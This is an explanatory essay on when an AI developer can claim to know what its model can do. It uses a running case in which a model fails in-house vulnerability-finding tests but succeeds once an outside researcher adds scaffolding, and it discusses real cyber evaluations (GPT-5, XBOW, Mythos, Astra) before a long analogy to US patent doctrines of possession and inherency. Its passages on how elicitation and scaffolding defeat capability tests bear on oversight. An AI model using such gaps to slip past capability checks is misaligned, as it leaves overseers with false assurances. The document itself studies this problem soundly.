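# When a developer can be said to know what its model can do

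## The question, and the background it needs

Companies that build AI models publish capability statements about what their models can and cannot do. A company might tell customers that its new model writes working software, or tell a regulator that the model could not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. These statements rest mostly on tests the company ran before release. But people often discover more abilities later, when they find a better way of using the model or train it a little further. This raises the question of when a capability statement amounts to knowledge, and what should follow when it turns out to be wrong.

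Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to know whether it can find serious flaws in unfamiliar software, the kind that let an attacker break in. Its staff assemble a set of test programs and ask the model to find the flaw in each. The model finds none. The developer releases the model and announces that it cannot find serious flaws in unfamiliar software. Six months later an outside researcher takes the same model, which nobody has retrained, and builds better software around it that lets it run the programs, keep notes and attempt each task many times. The model now succeeds on most of the developer's tasks.

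What did the developer know on the day of release, and what was it entitled to say? If a criminal copies the researcher's set-up and breaks into a hospital's network, who should pay for the damage?

The developer knew that its staff had run certain tests in a certain way and that the model had failed them. If the model could in fact find the flaws, the developer did not know that it couldn't, because nobody can know something false, however careful they have been. But perhaps the researcher's software did the hard part, and the model on its own was as limited as the developer thought.

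### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, an essay or a computer program. Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer, whereas a model learns from examples, as explained in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. For text, the model usually has to predict the next fragment of a passage. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

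Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on selected material, or rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

Nobody writes down a list of a model's abilities at any point in its development. A spreadsheet program's maker can list its functions because a programmer wrote each one. A model's developer chooses the data, the network and the training exercise, and training produces an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, with no labels such as "finds memory errors". Many skills help a model predict text well, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights which ones it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood and warns that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

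Developers know something about what a model can do before testing it. They train it heavily for some skills, such as programming, and they can extrapolate from earlier models. But to learn whether it has a particular ability, such as finding flaws in a program it has never seen, they mostly have to test it.

### Prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning

Testing what a model can do is not straightforward, because its performance depends on how people use it. The simplest thing they can vary is the prompt, the text they give the model to work from. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that can add. If the prompt fully explains and demonstrates how to multiply by repeated addition, the model can multiply too. They think researchers have no good way to tell whether such a prompt reveals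 an ability or teaches one on the spot.

People can also let the model do more computing while it works on a task. This is called inference compute, and it is separate from the computing used in training. Some models use it to reason at length before answering. It can also be used for repeated attempts, which can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent failed a simple hacking exercise in all sixteen of its tries, but solved it once when given thirty.

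Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work without changing its weights. The model in the running case improves through scaffolding. Scaffolding is so common when people use models for security work that *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, scores configurations, each pairing one model with one scaffold.

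Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger ones. A fine-tuned model is in one sense a new model, so a developer might reasonably say that its statement was about the old one. The developer in the running case can't say this, because the researcher used the same weights the developer had tested.

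In real disputes, it is often less clear which version of a model was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of a public argument about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview to two versions sharing one name. Some people had compared the early version with a rival model and found them about equal. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Anyone who wants to show that a developer missed something must first establish that the developer and the later tester tested the same weights.

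### What a test can tell the developer

A capability test consists of a set of tasks, a model, a scaffold and a way of counting successes. Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to get the best performance out of the model. The GPT-5 release is an example of this in practice, and is about as close to the running case as any real event.

In August 2025 OpenAI tested its new models on five exercises in simulated computer networks. The models had a Linux machine with standard attack tools and thirty tries at each exercise. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the five without help. It occasionally solved two of the easier ones when given a rough plan as a hint. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk. It also wrote that results on a related set of hacking puzzles "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", since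 better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

Eight days later XBOW, a company with an automated system for probing websites for security holes, announced that GPT-5 was its best model yet. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that the system's pass rate on internal benchmarks rose from 55% with a mixture of earlier models to 79% with GPT-5. With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. They did not dispute OpenAI's measurements, but explained that the model had expertise OpenAI's tests had failed to bring out.

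That may be right, but XBOW's numbers don't establish it. They compare GPT-5 with earlier models inside one scaffold. The running case needs a comparison of GPT-5 inside and outside the scaffold on the same tasks, which they don't provide. XBOW also had a product to promote.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes that sort of comparison on a small scale. With the full pipeline around it, the model found all nine flaws planted in a program of about 550 lines. The researchers then switched off the hand-built aids, including a layer of text-matching rules, and kept the model and the target the same. This time, none of the model's findings was confirmed by a crash of the program. One could take this as proof of how much a bare test misses. The researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson, that people credit models with successes that belong to the scaffold. Both readings fit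 the results, and the developer in the running case would surely argue for the second.

The strength of that defence depends on what the scaffold contains. Rules that match the flaws in a particular program come close to supplying the answer, while a notebook and a way of running code do not. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security engineer Niels Provos describes a scaffold of the more general kind. One agent uses a running journal to decide which specialist agent to call next, and never reads the target's source code itself. An early version located a 1998 flaw in the OpenBSD operating system but did not demonstrate that the flaw was real. Provos then guided a model through the demonstration by hand and used the results to improve the prompts and the journal-keeping. After those changes, the workflow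 found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, using models that anyone could already buy or download.

Some of the later checking still needed human help. A smaller model that Provos tried could not run the workflow at all, which suggests that the result depended on the model as well as the scaffold.

This sort of thing may be common. When companies with access to Mythos Preview began reporting far more vulnerabilities in spring 2026, it looked like a leap in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, accepts that the model was a big advance in exploiting flaws but is less sure that it was one in finding them. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them.

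Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mainly concerned with this error, in which a model scores well and then disappoints in real work. Missed abilities matter more when a developer uses a test to argue for fewer safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's version of this argument, in which a model needs no safeguards against a kind of misuse if tests indicate that it lacks the capability to cause severe harm that way. They add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. This is a serious qualification, because the argument depends on others failing to do what the developer failed to do.

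Developers don't always make claims as flat as the one in the running case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. By 1 September it had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet that level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at release two days later, says that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". "Cannot", "does not meet the threshold", "cannot rule out" and "can, with the right tools" are different claims, and each needs different evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration.

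### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about cases like this one mixes up three things:

- whether the model has the capability
- whether the developer knows that it does
- whether the developer is answerable for it

Whether the model has the capability depends on the model, not on whether the developer ever tested it. The question is still hard because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". Until they do, two people can look at the same results from the outside researcher and disagree about what the model could do all along.

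What the developer knows depends on its evidence. A model can be released with an undiscovered capability, meaning one its developer has not recognised. The developer can still make true statements about its own knowledge. During the GPT-5 assessments, for instance, OpenAI assured METR, a research nonprofit that was testing how well the model could work on its own, that there were no elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI was describing what its people had found by then, so the statement could be true even if such a technique existed and somebody discovered it the following week.

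Whether the developer is answerable is a question for law and policy, and the answer doesn't follow automatically from the other two. A developer may know about a dangerous ability, warn everybody, take sensible precautions and owe nothing when a criminal gets round them. A developer that didn't know about the ability may still owe a great deal, because the law sometimes treats a party as knowing what it should have found out, and sometimes makes a party pay regardless of what it knew. So neither the model's having had the ability all along nor the developer's ignorance of it settles whether the developer is to blame.

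### Why patent law comes into it

A patent is a right that a government grants to an inventor to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application date. In exchange, the inventor publishes a description that others in the field can learn from. This bargain makes sense only if the applicant has something to describe, so the applicant has to show that by the filing date it had invented what it claims. Otherwise a chemist could claim every drug that cures a certain disease without having made one, wait for somebody else to do the work, and then demand payment. Having the invention by the filing date is called possession, and courts have developed detailed tests for it.

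Patent cases resemble the running case in that someone stated on a particular date what they had, and other people later learned more about it. Courts have had to decide many times what a party really had on that date, as opposed to what it hoped for or would have found with more work. They have also dealt with properties that existed before anyone noticed them. People who argue about AI capabilities face similar problems but have much less practice with them.

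Patent law is only an analogy here, and the analogy needs testing. Courts do not apply patent rules to capability statements, and meeting every patent standard would not by itself satisfy any legal duty a developer has about its model. Patent applicants want to claim as much as they can, so the rules mostly guard against overclaiming, but the developer in the running case said its model could do less than it turned out to do. A flat "cannot" would seem to require proof that the model lacks abilities nobody has found yet, and patent law has no ready-made form for that kind of proof.

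## When patent law says an inventor possesses an invention

A US patent application has two main parts. The specification explains the invention, usually with drawings. The claims are numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. Courts often must decide whether a specification supports everything the applicant has claimed.

Patent law has four overlapping ideas about when an inventor possesses an invention, and an example illustrates two of them. Suppose a chemist wants a glue that sets under water. In March she writes down a recipe that combines a particular resin and hardener in stated proportions. If the recipe is complete enough that mixing the glue takes only ordinary skill, she has achieved conception, meaning that she has a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In June she mixes the glue, joins two tiles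 in a tank of water and finds that they hold. This is reduction to practice, meaning that she has made the invention and established that it works for its purpose.

In July she files her application, and the specification has to meet two further requirements. It must contain a written description showing that she invented this glue. It must also enable the glue, which means teaching a skilled person to make and use it without "undue experimentation". The skilled person is a hypothetical practitioner of ordinary skill, and under patent law an application is read as that person would read it. Some experimentation is acceptable, and *Disclosing the undisclosable* (Rao and Hopfinger, 2026) lists eight factors that courts weigh in deciding how much is too much, including the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field and whether the specification has working examples.

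An inventor can patent something that nobody has built. If the application describes and enables the invention well enough, the law treats the filing itself as a "constructive" reduction to practice.

Describing an invention and enabling it are separate requirements, though a good specification usually does both. If the chemist names one hardener in her application and later claims glues made with two related ones, any competent chemist could make those glues by copying her method, so she has enabled them. But she hasn't described them, because nothing she filed shows that she had thought of them. She could also describe a new hardener without enabling it, by giving its exact structure but no way to make it.

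Applicants still lose patents on both grounds. McDermott (2026), in *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification*, reports that in July 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that Wyeth had not enabled certain claims to methods of treating cancer. Two weeks earlier, the same court had ruled against the drug company Enanta over a coronavirus patent. Enanta wanted its patent to take the earlier date of a provisional application, a preliminary filing. According to Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Affirms Enanta Coronavirus Patent Invalid for Lack of Written Description Support*, that filing did not adequately describe a chemical group the patent claimed. Without the earlier date, the whole patent was invalid.

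### The test in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly*

The leading case on written description is *Ariad v. Eli Lilly*, which the full Federal Circuit decided in 2010. The inventors were the first to identify NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes when the body responds to infection. Too much of this response can be harmful, so they reasoned that reducing NF-κB activity might relieve the symptoms of certain diseases. They applied for a patent on 21 April 1989. The disputed claims covered methods of reducing the protein's activity in cells with any substance that would do so. Ariad, Harvard, MIT and the Whitehead Institute sued Eli Lilly over two of its drugs the day the patent issued in 2002, and a jury found for Ariad.

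The Federal Circuit held the claims invalid. In its opinion, published online by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the court asked whether the application would show a skilled reader that the inventor possessed the invention on the filing date. The judges admitted that the word "possession" had "never been very enlightening" and preferred "possession as shown in the disclosure". Under this objective test, a court reads the application as a skilled person would have on that date and decides whether it describes something the applicant had actually invented. An applicant can pass without having built anything, but fails if the application doesn't describe the invention, even with a working sample in the laboratory.

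Ariad's application suggested three kinds of molecule that might reduce NF-κB activity, and the court went through them in turn:

- Specific inhibitors would stop NF-κB from attaching to DNA. The only example was a natural protein, I-κB, that holds NF-κB inactive. The inventors did not disclose the DNA sequence for it until 1991. In 1989 they had offered what the court called a vague functional description and "an invitation for further research".
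- Dominantly interfering molecules would be cut-down copies of NF-κB that occupy its place on the DNA without switching the gene on. The application gave no examples. The idea could work only if two regions of the protein were separate, and the application did not disclose that they were.
- Decoy molecules would be short pieces of DNA for NF-κB to attach to instead of its real target. Here the inventors did give sequences, so they had described the molecules. They had hardly described using them to reduce NF-κB activity, beyond saying that it would happen.

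Ariad pointed out that skilled workers had put some of this into practice soon after 1989, and that a 1990 publication reported using decoys successfully. The court refused to count either, because both came after the filing date. The rule is strict, but without it an applicant could file a guess and claim it as an invention once other people's experiments had confirmed it.

Ariad also complained that the rule hurts universities, which make basic discoveries but often lack the money to work out the applications. The judges accepted that it might, but said the law was meant to work this way. They quoted the Supreme Court's earlier remark that a patent "is not a hunting license", meaning that an inventor earns a patent by finding something, not just by looking for it.

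### From one example to a whole class

Ariad had no worked example. Applicants more often have one or two and claim the whole class those examples belong to. In an earlier case that the *Ariad* opinion discusses, the University of California described the insulin gene sequence of one species and claimed the sequences for all mammals, or all vertebrates. The Federal Circuit held in 1997 that such a claim defined a useful result and not the thing that achieves it. To describe a class, an applicant must disclose either a representative number of its members or their shared structural features, so that a skilled person can recognise the rest. The court has refused to say how many examples are enough. The number depends on how varied the class is and how predictable the field is, and it changes as the field advances.

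The rule also applies outside biology. *LizardTech v. Earth Resource Mapping* (2005) concerned software for compressing digital images. The patent disclosed one way of producing a seamless result, and one of its claims covered every way of doing so. The Federal Circuit held that a skilled reader would not have understood that the patentee had invented a general method. It compared the patentee to someone who builds one fuel-efficient engine and claims all fuel-efficient engines, however they work.

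In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court reached a similar result through enablement. Amgen had claimed all antibodies that bind to certain places on a protein called PCSK9 and so help the body remove cholesterol. It had disclosed the sequences of 26, but the claims might cover millions. Its two procedures for finding more amounted to making candidates and testing whether they worked. The Court held unanimously that an applicant who claims a whole class must enable the whole class, though others may need to do a reasonable amount of experimentation. A few examples can be enough if the applicant also identifies a general quality that makes members of the class work.

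Alexander Graham Bell passed a test of this kind even though he had no fully working telephone when he applied for his patent, according to *A Brief Defense of the Written Description Requirement* (2010), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*. The Supreme Court upheld his broad claim to transmitting speech electrically because he had found the principle that made it possible, which was to vary a continuous current gradually. Earlier inventors had switched the current on and off. Knowing why an example works can therefore support a broader claim than knowing only that it works.

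"Full scope" can't mean everything a claim covers, though. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, observe that most patents also cover devices that add new elements to the invention, so their scope is effectively infinite and nobody could disclose it all. They criticise the Supreme Court for not addressing this puzzle in *Amgen*.

### Claims to what an AI system achieves

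Software applicants face the same problem when they claim what a machine-learning system achieves without explaining how it does so. Rao and Hopfinger describe three appeals to the US patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where applicants can challenge an examiner's rejection of a claim.

In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the claims included a model trained to decide which group a user belonged to. The examiner objected that the applicants had not supplied the algorithm. The Board disagreed because the applicants had stated the type of model, the training method, the training inputs and the desired outputs. A skilled person could choose any suitable model and train it by well-known methods.

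The Board reached the opposite result in *Ex parte Allen* (2021). The applicants claimed a system that reads a patient's medical data, lists the patient's medications and scores them to decide whether to remove any from the list. They did not explain how the system produced, weighted or compared the scores, except to say that an expert might set the weights or the system might learn them "through a machine learning process, or the like". Because the scoring was the inventive part, the Board held that the applicants had described a result but not the invention.

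*Ex parte Lev* (2024) was about enablement. The applicants claimed a way of detecting anomalies with generative adversarial networks, a well-known technique that trains two neural networks against each other. They argued that they needed to explain only their new way of handling the data and could treat the networks as a black box. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the layout of the networks and an analysis of whether training would be stable. The Board upheld the rejection, even though it acknowledged that the field was mature and its practitioners highly skilled.

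*Allen* applies *Ariad* to software. *Lev* is harder to reconcile with *Kirti*, where the Board let skilled people fill in the details of known methods. The two cases concern different requirements, and the applicants in *Lev* had called their own task "extremely complex", which may explain the difference. Rao and Hopfinger also point out that two training runs with the same code and data can produce models that perform differently, so even complete instructions may not reproduce what the applicant had. Chemists seldom have this difficulty on the same scale.

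### The CRISPR dispute

Most of these cases depend on what an applicant wrote in the application. In the dispute over CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing, the judges also had to decide what a group of scientists had in mind and how to weigh their doubts.

In CRISPR-Cas9, which comes from bacteria, a strand of RNA called the guide directs a protein called Cas9 to the place where it cuts DNA. In 2012 a team that included Jennifer Doudna of the University of California and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that a version with a single guide could cut DNA in a test tube. Doudna and Charpentier later won a Nobel Prize for this work. Their side and the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, where Feng Zhang led the research, dispute who invented the use of CRISPR-Cas9 in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up plants, animals and people.

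The California side filed in May 2012 and Broad in December. Broad paid $70 for faster examination, according to Broad Institute's *For journalists*, its own account of the dispute, and received its patent first, in April 2014. Filing first did not decide the dispute, because US law favours the first to invent for applications of that age and the first to file for newer ones. Knobbe Martens' *One Battle After Another* explains that a party can win under the older rule by being first to reduce the invention to practice, or by conceiving it first and then working diligently to reduce it to practice.

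The first round of litigation ended in 2018 with Broad keeping its patents. The Federal Circuit agreed with the Board that editing in eukaryotic cells was a separate invention, because in 2012 a skilled person would not reasonably have expected the test-tube system to work there. An examiner then granted one of California's early applications without limiting it to any type of cell, and in 2019 the Board opened a second proceeding to decide who had been first in eukaryotic cells.

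The Board found in February 2022 that Broad had reduced the invention to practice by 5 October 2012, the day Zhang's group submitted its results to the journal *Science*. California offered evidence that it had succeeded by 9 August, but this did not convince the Board, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California therefore had to show that its scientists had conceived the invention before October. Its main exhibit was a notebook page from March 2012 on which Martin Jínek, a member of the team, had set out the elements of the system.

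Months of failed experiments and gloomy emails followed that page. *A “Bare Hope of A Result”* (Sherkow, 2025) quotes remarks that results were "disappointing" and that there was "no good news". The Board concluded that people so unsure of their idea did not yet have a definite and permanent one, and ruled for Broad.

On 12 May 2025 the Federal Circuit set that ruling aside. It held that the Board had confused conception with reduction to practice by requiring the scientists to "know their invention would work", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*. An inventor doesn't need that knowledge at the time of conception. The invention must eventually work, so nobody can conceive a perpetual-motion machine, but inventors can doubt an idea that is already complete. The doubts matter if they led the scientists to change the design.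 The court also told the Board to consider whether routine methods would have been enough to carry out Jínek's plan, and what it meant that other laboratories had soon succeeded.

The court sent the question of who had conceived the invention first back to the Board, which again found for Broad on 26 March 2026. This time the Board asked whether a scientist of ordinary skill could have got from the notebook page to a working system without extensive research. It defined such a person, Wilson Sonsini reports, as a practising research scientist with a PhD who is familiar with routine techniques. Some laboratories had succeeded quickly after California published its test-tube results, while others had failed, including some of California's own collaborators. The Board found that the successful laboratories had "capabilities superior to those of the ordinary skilled artisan", as quoted in Morrison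 Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP*. It also found that California's scientists were still working out important parts of the invention after Broad had finished.

The two rulings are consistent because the Federal Circuit said what conception requires, and the Board then found that California's evidence did not meet that standard. The court had not told the Board to ignore the scientists' doubts. IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* quotes the Board's explanation that its mistake had been to rely almost entirely on those doubts. In 2025 the court had upheld a finding that California's 2012 provisional applications described the core components but did not show possession of a system that worked in eukaryotic cells. The Board counted this against California too.

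California also argued that one of Broad's inventors had taken the idea from its team. By Broad's own timeline, a colleague passed Zhang information from a scientific conference on 26 June 2012, including California's single-guide design, and two days later Zhang's laboratory ordered sequences to build a single-guide system. The Board did not need to resolve this argument, because a party can't show that someone took its invention without first showing that it had conceived it.

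Sherkow, a law professor, thinks the 2025 decision contradicts itself. He argues that conception is about what went on in the inventor's mind, and that other laboratories' success can't show what Jínek was thinking in March 2012. The court held in 2018 that the California team had no reasonable expectation of success, and Sherkow finds it hard to believe that the team could still have had a complete idea that needed only routine work. He is right that other people's results can't show whether an inventor recognised an invention. Those results are better evidence of whether the idea was complete, because if ordinary scientists can carry out a plan as written, not much was missing from it.

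The Board's way of discounting those results is also questionable. In an unpredictable field, the first laboratories to succeed will usually be exceptionally good. If their success never counts, an inventor in such a field will struggle to prove conception before somebody has done the experiment, which is close to the requirement the Federal Circuit had just rejected.

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Judgment* (2026) refuses the disputed claims in all 14 of California's applications. California had nine weeks to appeal to the Federal Circuit. Wilson Sonsini expected an appeal to be difficult, because the court generally defers to the Board on questions of fact. Even a final win over California would not give Broad a clear title, because two other companies, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, have rival claims that the Board had suspended until this dispute ended.

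### What possession is supposed to mean

Patent scholars disagree about what a patent application is for. Traditionally, its purpose is to teach the public something in exchange for the patent. In *Possession in Patent Law* (2006), the law professor Timothy Holbrook doubted that teaching is its main purpose and treated the application chiefly as evidence that the inventor had the invention. In his view, enablement is itself a test of possession, because someone who can tell a skilled person how to make a thing probably has it.

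Ariad's lawyers gave a different argument for why enablement should be enough. They said there was no reason to require more of an application once it identifies an invention and teaches people to make it.

*A Brief Defense of the Written Description Requirement* disputes this, arguing that someone can give good instructions for finding a thing without having found it. Its example is *University of Rochester v. Searle* (2004). Researchers had found a way to test whether an anti-inflammatory drug acts on one enzyme but not another, which would avoid certain side effects. Their patent claimed the treatment of patients with any drug that passed the test, but they had not identified one. A skilled person could arguably have found such a drug by running the test, so perhaps the researchers had enabled the treatment, but they had not run the test themselves.

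The essay therefore proposes dropping "possession" as ambiguous and asking instead whether the application shows conception. In its example, two applicants file on the same day. One has nearly conceived an invention and says that any skilled person could easily finish the experiments. The other has conceived it and describes the results. The second would plainly win a contest between them, and the essay questions why the first should get a patent merely because no rival filed. Oddly, it also concludes that Ariad's own claims may have passed this test, which suggests that conception is less precise than the argument requires. The CRISPR litigation suggests the same, since the judges had notebooks and emails as evidence and still disagreed about what conception requires.

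A simpler proposal is to require inventors to build the invention before they apply for a patent. Christopher Cotropia, another law professor, argued for this in *The Folly of Early Filing in Patent Law* (2009) because he thought the present rules encourage people to patent half-developed ideas that they may never turn into products. A working version would be much better evidence than a judge's reading of a notebook. But the rule would have prevented Bell from filing when he did, and it would favour applicants who can afford to build prototypes.

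Building a working engine would also not settle how much its inventor may claim. It would prove possession of that engine, but a court would still have to decide how many others the inventor possessed. Masur and Ouellette see this as the underlying tension in the disclosure rules. If inventors could claim only the exact thing they had made, rivals would change a detail and patents would be nearly worthless, but any broader claim risks giving inventors rights to something they never possessed.

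## Properties that were present but that nobody had noticed

A chemist who invented an underwater glue might learn, years after she began selling it, that the glue also kills mould. Patent lawyers would call its ability to kill mould an inherent property, meaning one that a product or process necessarily has, whether or not anyone has recognised it. The developer in the running case may be in much the same position, because the ability to find software flaws turned up in weights it had already made, tested and released.

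In their law review article *Inherency*, Burk and Lemley (2005) call inherency perhaps the most elusive doctrine in patent law. Judges seem to contradict each other about whether an unnoticed property counts. Much of the confusion clears up once one asks what someone is using the property to prove.

### Blocking a later patent

A patent must claim something new. If a single earlier publication, product or use already contained everything in the claim, lawyers say it anticipates the claim, and the claim is invalid. Inherency applies when the earlier source doesn't mention part of the claim, but that part was there anyway.

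The Federal Circuit's *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003) is the leading example. The body converts Schering's allergy drug loratadine, sold as Claritin, into a slightly different compound, DCL, which also relieves allergies. Schering obtained a patent on loratadine in 1981 and another on DCL in 1987. When the first patent expired, other companies prepared to sell generic loratadine. Schering sued them for infringing the second, because every patient who swallowed a generic pill would make DCL.

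The court held the DCL claims invalid. The 1981 patent never mentioned DCL, but it described giving patients loratadine, which the body converts to DCL. All 144 patients in Schering's trials had measurable amounts of DCL, as did all 864 in studies that the generic companies cited. It didn't matter that nobody reading the patent would have known this. The judges relied on an old principle that whatever would infringe a claim if it came later anticipates the claim if it came earlier. If taking loratadine in 2003 infringed Schering's claim to DCL, then the 1981 instructions for taking the drug anticipated that claim.

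The same court had decided a case about broccoli sprouts the year before. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found that the sprouts of some broccoli varieties are unusually rich in substances that help the body dispose of carcinogens, and they patented ways of growing and eating them for that purpose. People already ate broccoli sprouts. According to Sproutnet's *Patent Battle a Big Victory for Farmers*, an account on a sprout industry website, the judges accepted that Brassica, the company behind the patents, might have recognised "something quite interesting" but held that it "has not invented anything new".

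A sale can have the same effect even if neither the buyer nor the seller knows about the property. Burk and Lemley describe a case from 1999 in which an Australian company had shipped a drug compound to the United States. Neither side knew that some of it was in a form called Form IV. Another company later patented that form, but the earlier sale invalidated the patent.

### Proving who invented first

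In contests under the older first-to-invent rule, courts do not let applicants win by pointing to something they had made without noticing it. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), as Burk and Lemley describe it, an applicant claimed to have conceived an invention before discovering some of its properties, arguing that those properties had always been inherent in the work. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument. It would overlook an applicant's ignorance of a property only if the property added nothing to the definition of the disputed invention.

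*Mycogen v. Monsanto*, from the same month, shows more clearly what counts as noticing. Both companies had altered a bacterial gene so that crops would produce more of a protein that kills insects. Mycogen's patents dated from 9 September 1988, but Monsanto's scientists had already grown such plants and tested them successfully that August. Mycogen objected that these scientists had not appreciated the method its patents claimed, which was to change codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, to ones that plants use more often. It argued that Monsanto had thought in terms of single letters.

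Judge Clevenger (2001), in *Mycogen Plant Science, Inc. v. Monsanto Company*, wrote that an inventor needs "contemporaneous recognition and appreciation of the invention", and that an accidental success nobody appreciated would not be enough. He upheld the jury's verdict for Monsanto because its team had been working on the problem since 1984, had tested the plants for this protein, and had understood the results at once. They did not need to have described their work in the words of Mycogen's claims.

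The applicant in the Federal Circuit's *Chen v. Bouchard* (2003) did worse. In July 1992, Chen applied for a patent on a process for making relatives of the cancer drug taxol. The process yielded two kinds of compound, but the application described only one. Bouchard claimed the other, more valuable kind, with a filing date in December 1992. Chen argued that the July application had covered that kind too, because anyone who followed the process would inevitably make it. According to a case summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the argument failed because the application gave no physical characteristics of the compound, and nothing showed that a skilled reader would have realised that the process produced it.

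Burk and Lemley take *Chen* to mean that nobody can invent a thing by producing it unknowingly. That reading is slightly generous, because the ruling on inherency concerned what Chen's application described. Chen separately tried to prove an earlier invention from laboratory records. That attempt failed partly because the person who wrote the notebooks did not testify and an outside test did not show that the sample had every feature in the claim. But the result is consistent with *Hitzeman* and *Mycogen*, and the Federal Circuit has continued to take the requirement seriously. Zuhn (2006) reports a later case in which the court set aside a judgment against more than 200 of Invitrogen's patent claims, because the lower court had misapplied the law of appreciation when it dated a rival group's conception.

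### Keeping an early filing date

A patent applicant can sometimes rely on a property that its earlier description of a product left out. Kennecott filed an application on a ceramic and later filed another that claimed the ceramic as having an "equiaxed microstructure", with grains of about the same size in every direction. Kyocera argued that the later claims could not have the first application's filing date because that application never mentioned the microstructure. But according to the opinion in OpenJurist's *Kennecott Corporation v. Kyocera International Inc*, Kyocera had conceded that anyone who followed the first application's examples would get a ceramic with that structure. The Federal Circuit gave Kennecott the earlier date.

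The Federal Circuit did something similar in *Yeda v. Abbott* (2016). An early patent application had given part of the sequence at one end of a protein, along with some of the protein's other traits. Only one protein matched that description, so the court held that the application inherently disclosed the rest of the sequence at that end (quoted in the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*).

These decisions are easier to reconcile with *Chen* than they look, because Kennecott had described its ceramic and later described it more fully, whereas Chen's application had left out the compound itself. Still, it isn't always obvious whether an overlooked thing is a further feature of something already described or a separate thing that nobody described.

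### Why nobody may end up with the patent

Burk and Lemley put the rules together by changing the facts of Chen's case a little:

1. Chen makes a solution that contains the second compound, fails to notice it, and puts the solution into public use.
2. Bouchard later identifies the compound and applies for a patent on it.
3. Chen finds out what was in the solution and claims to have invented the compound first. Chen loses, because a person who has not recognised an invention does not possess it.
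4. Bouchard loses too, if the public was already benefiting from the compound in Chen's solution, because a patent would take away something that people had.

So an unnoticed property can bind everybody, including the person who made the thing, without giving that person any right to it. Burk and Lemley admit this seems odd but think it makes sense. A patent rewards people for telling the public about an invention, which Chen could not do. If the public already benefits from the invention, there is no reason to reward Bouchard either. In their view, judges who block a patent for inherency often talk about whether anyone recognised the property, but decide the case by whether the public was getting the benefit.

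The most famous inherency case, *Tilghman v. Proctor* (1880), cannot settle whether they are right. The inventor had patented a process of heating animal fat with water under pressure to split it into glycerine and fatty acids, which are useful for making candles and soap. Steam engine operators had long greased their engines with tallow, and the same reaction probably took place inside. The only sign of it was a scum on the waste water. The Supreme Court thought it absurd to say that this anticipated the patent. But nobody had understood or used the scum, so the decision fits a theory based on knowledge as well as one based on benefit. The judges in *Schering* added that the record never established that the scum was fatty acid.

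Burk and Lemley need a case where people knew about something but did not benefit from it, and they offer *In re Seaborg* (1964). The chemist Glenn Seaborg claimed element 95, now called americium. An earlier reactor design would have produced at most a billionth of a gram of it in forty tons of radioactive material. Burk and Lemley say physicists knew from their calculations that it would be there, so Seaborg should have lost under a rule based on knowledge, but he won. They attribute this to the americium being useless until he isolated it. But the court's reason was that nobody could have detected it, and the judges were not even sure the reactor had made any. A 1909 case about light bulbs supports Burk and Lemley's theory better. The court upheld Edison's patent on a new arrangement of the wires, although a manufacturer had sometimes produced the same arrangement by mistake. The manufacturer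 knew about these bulbs and threw them away as defective.

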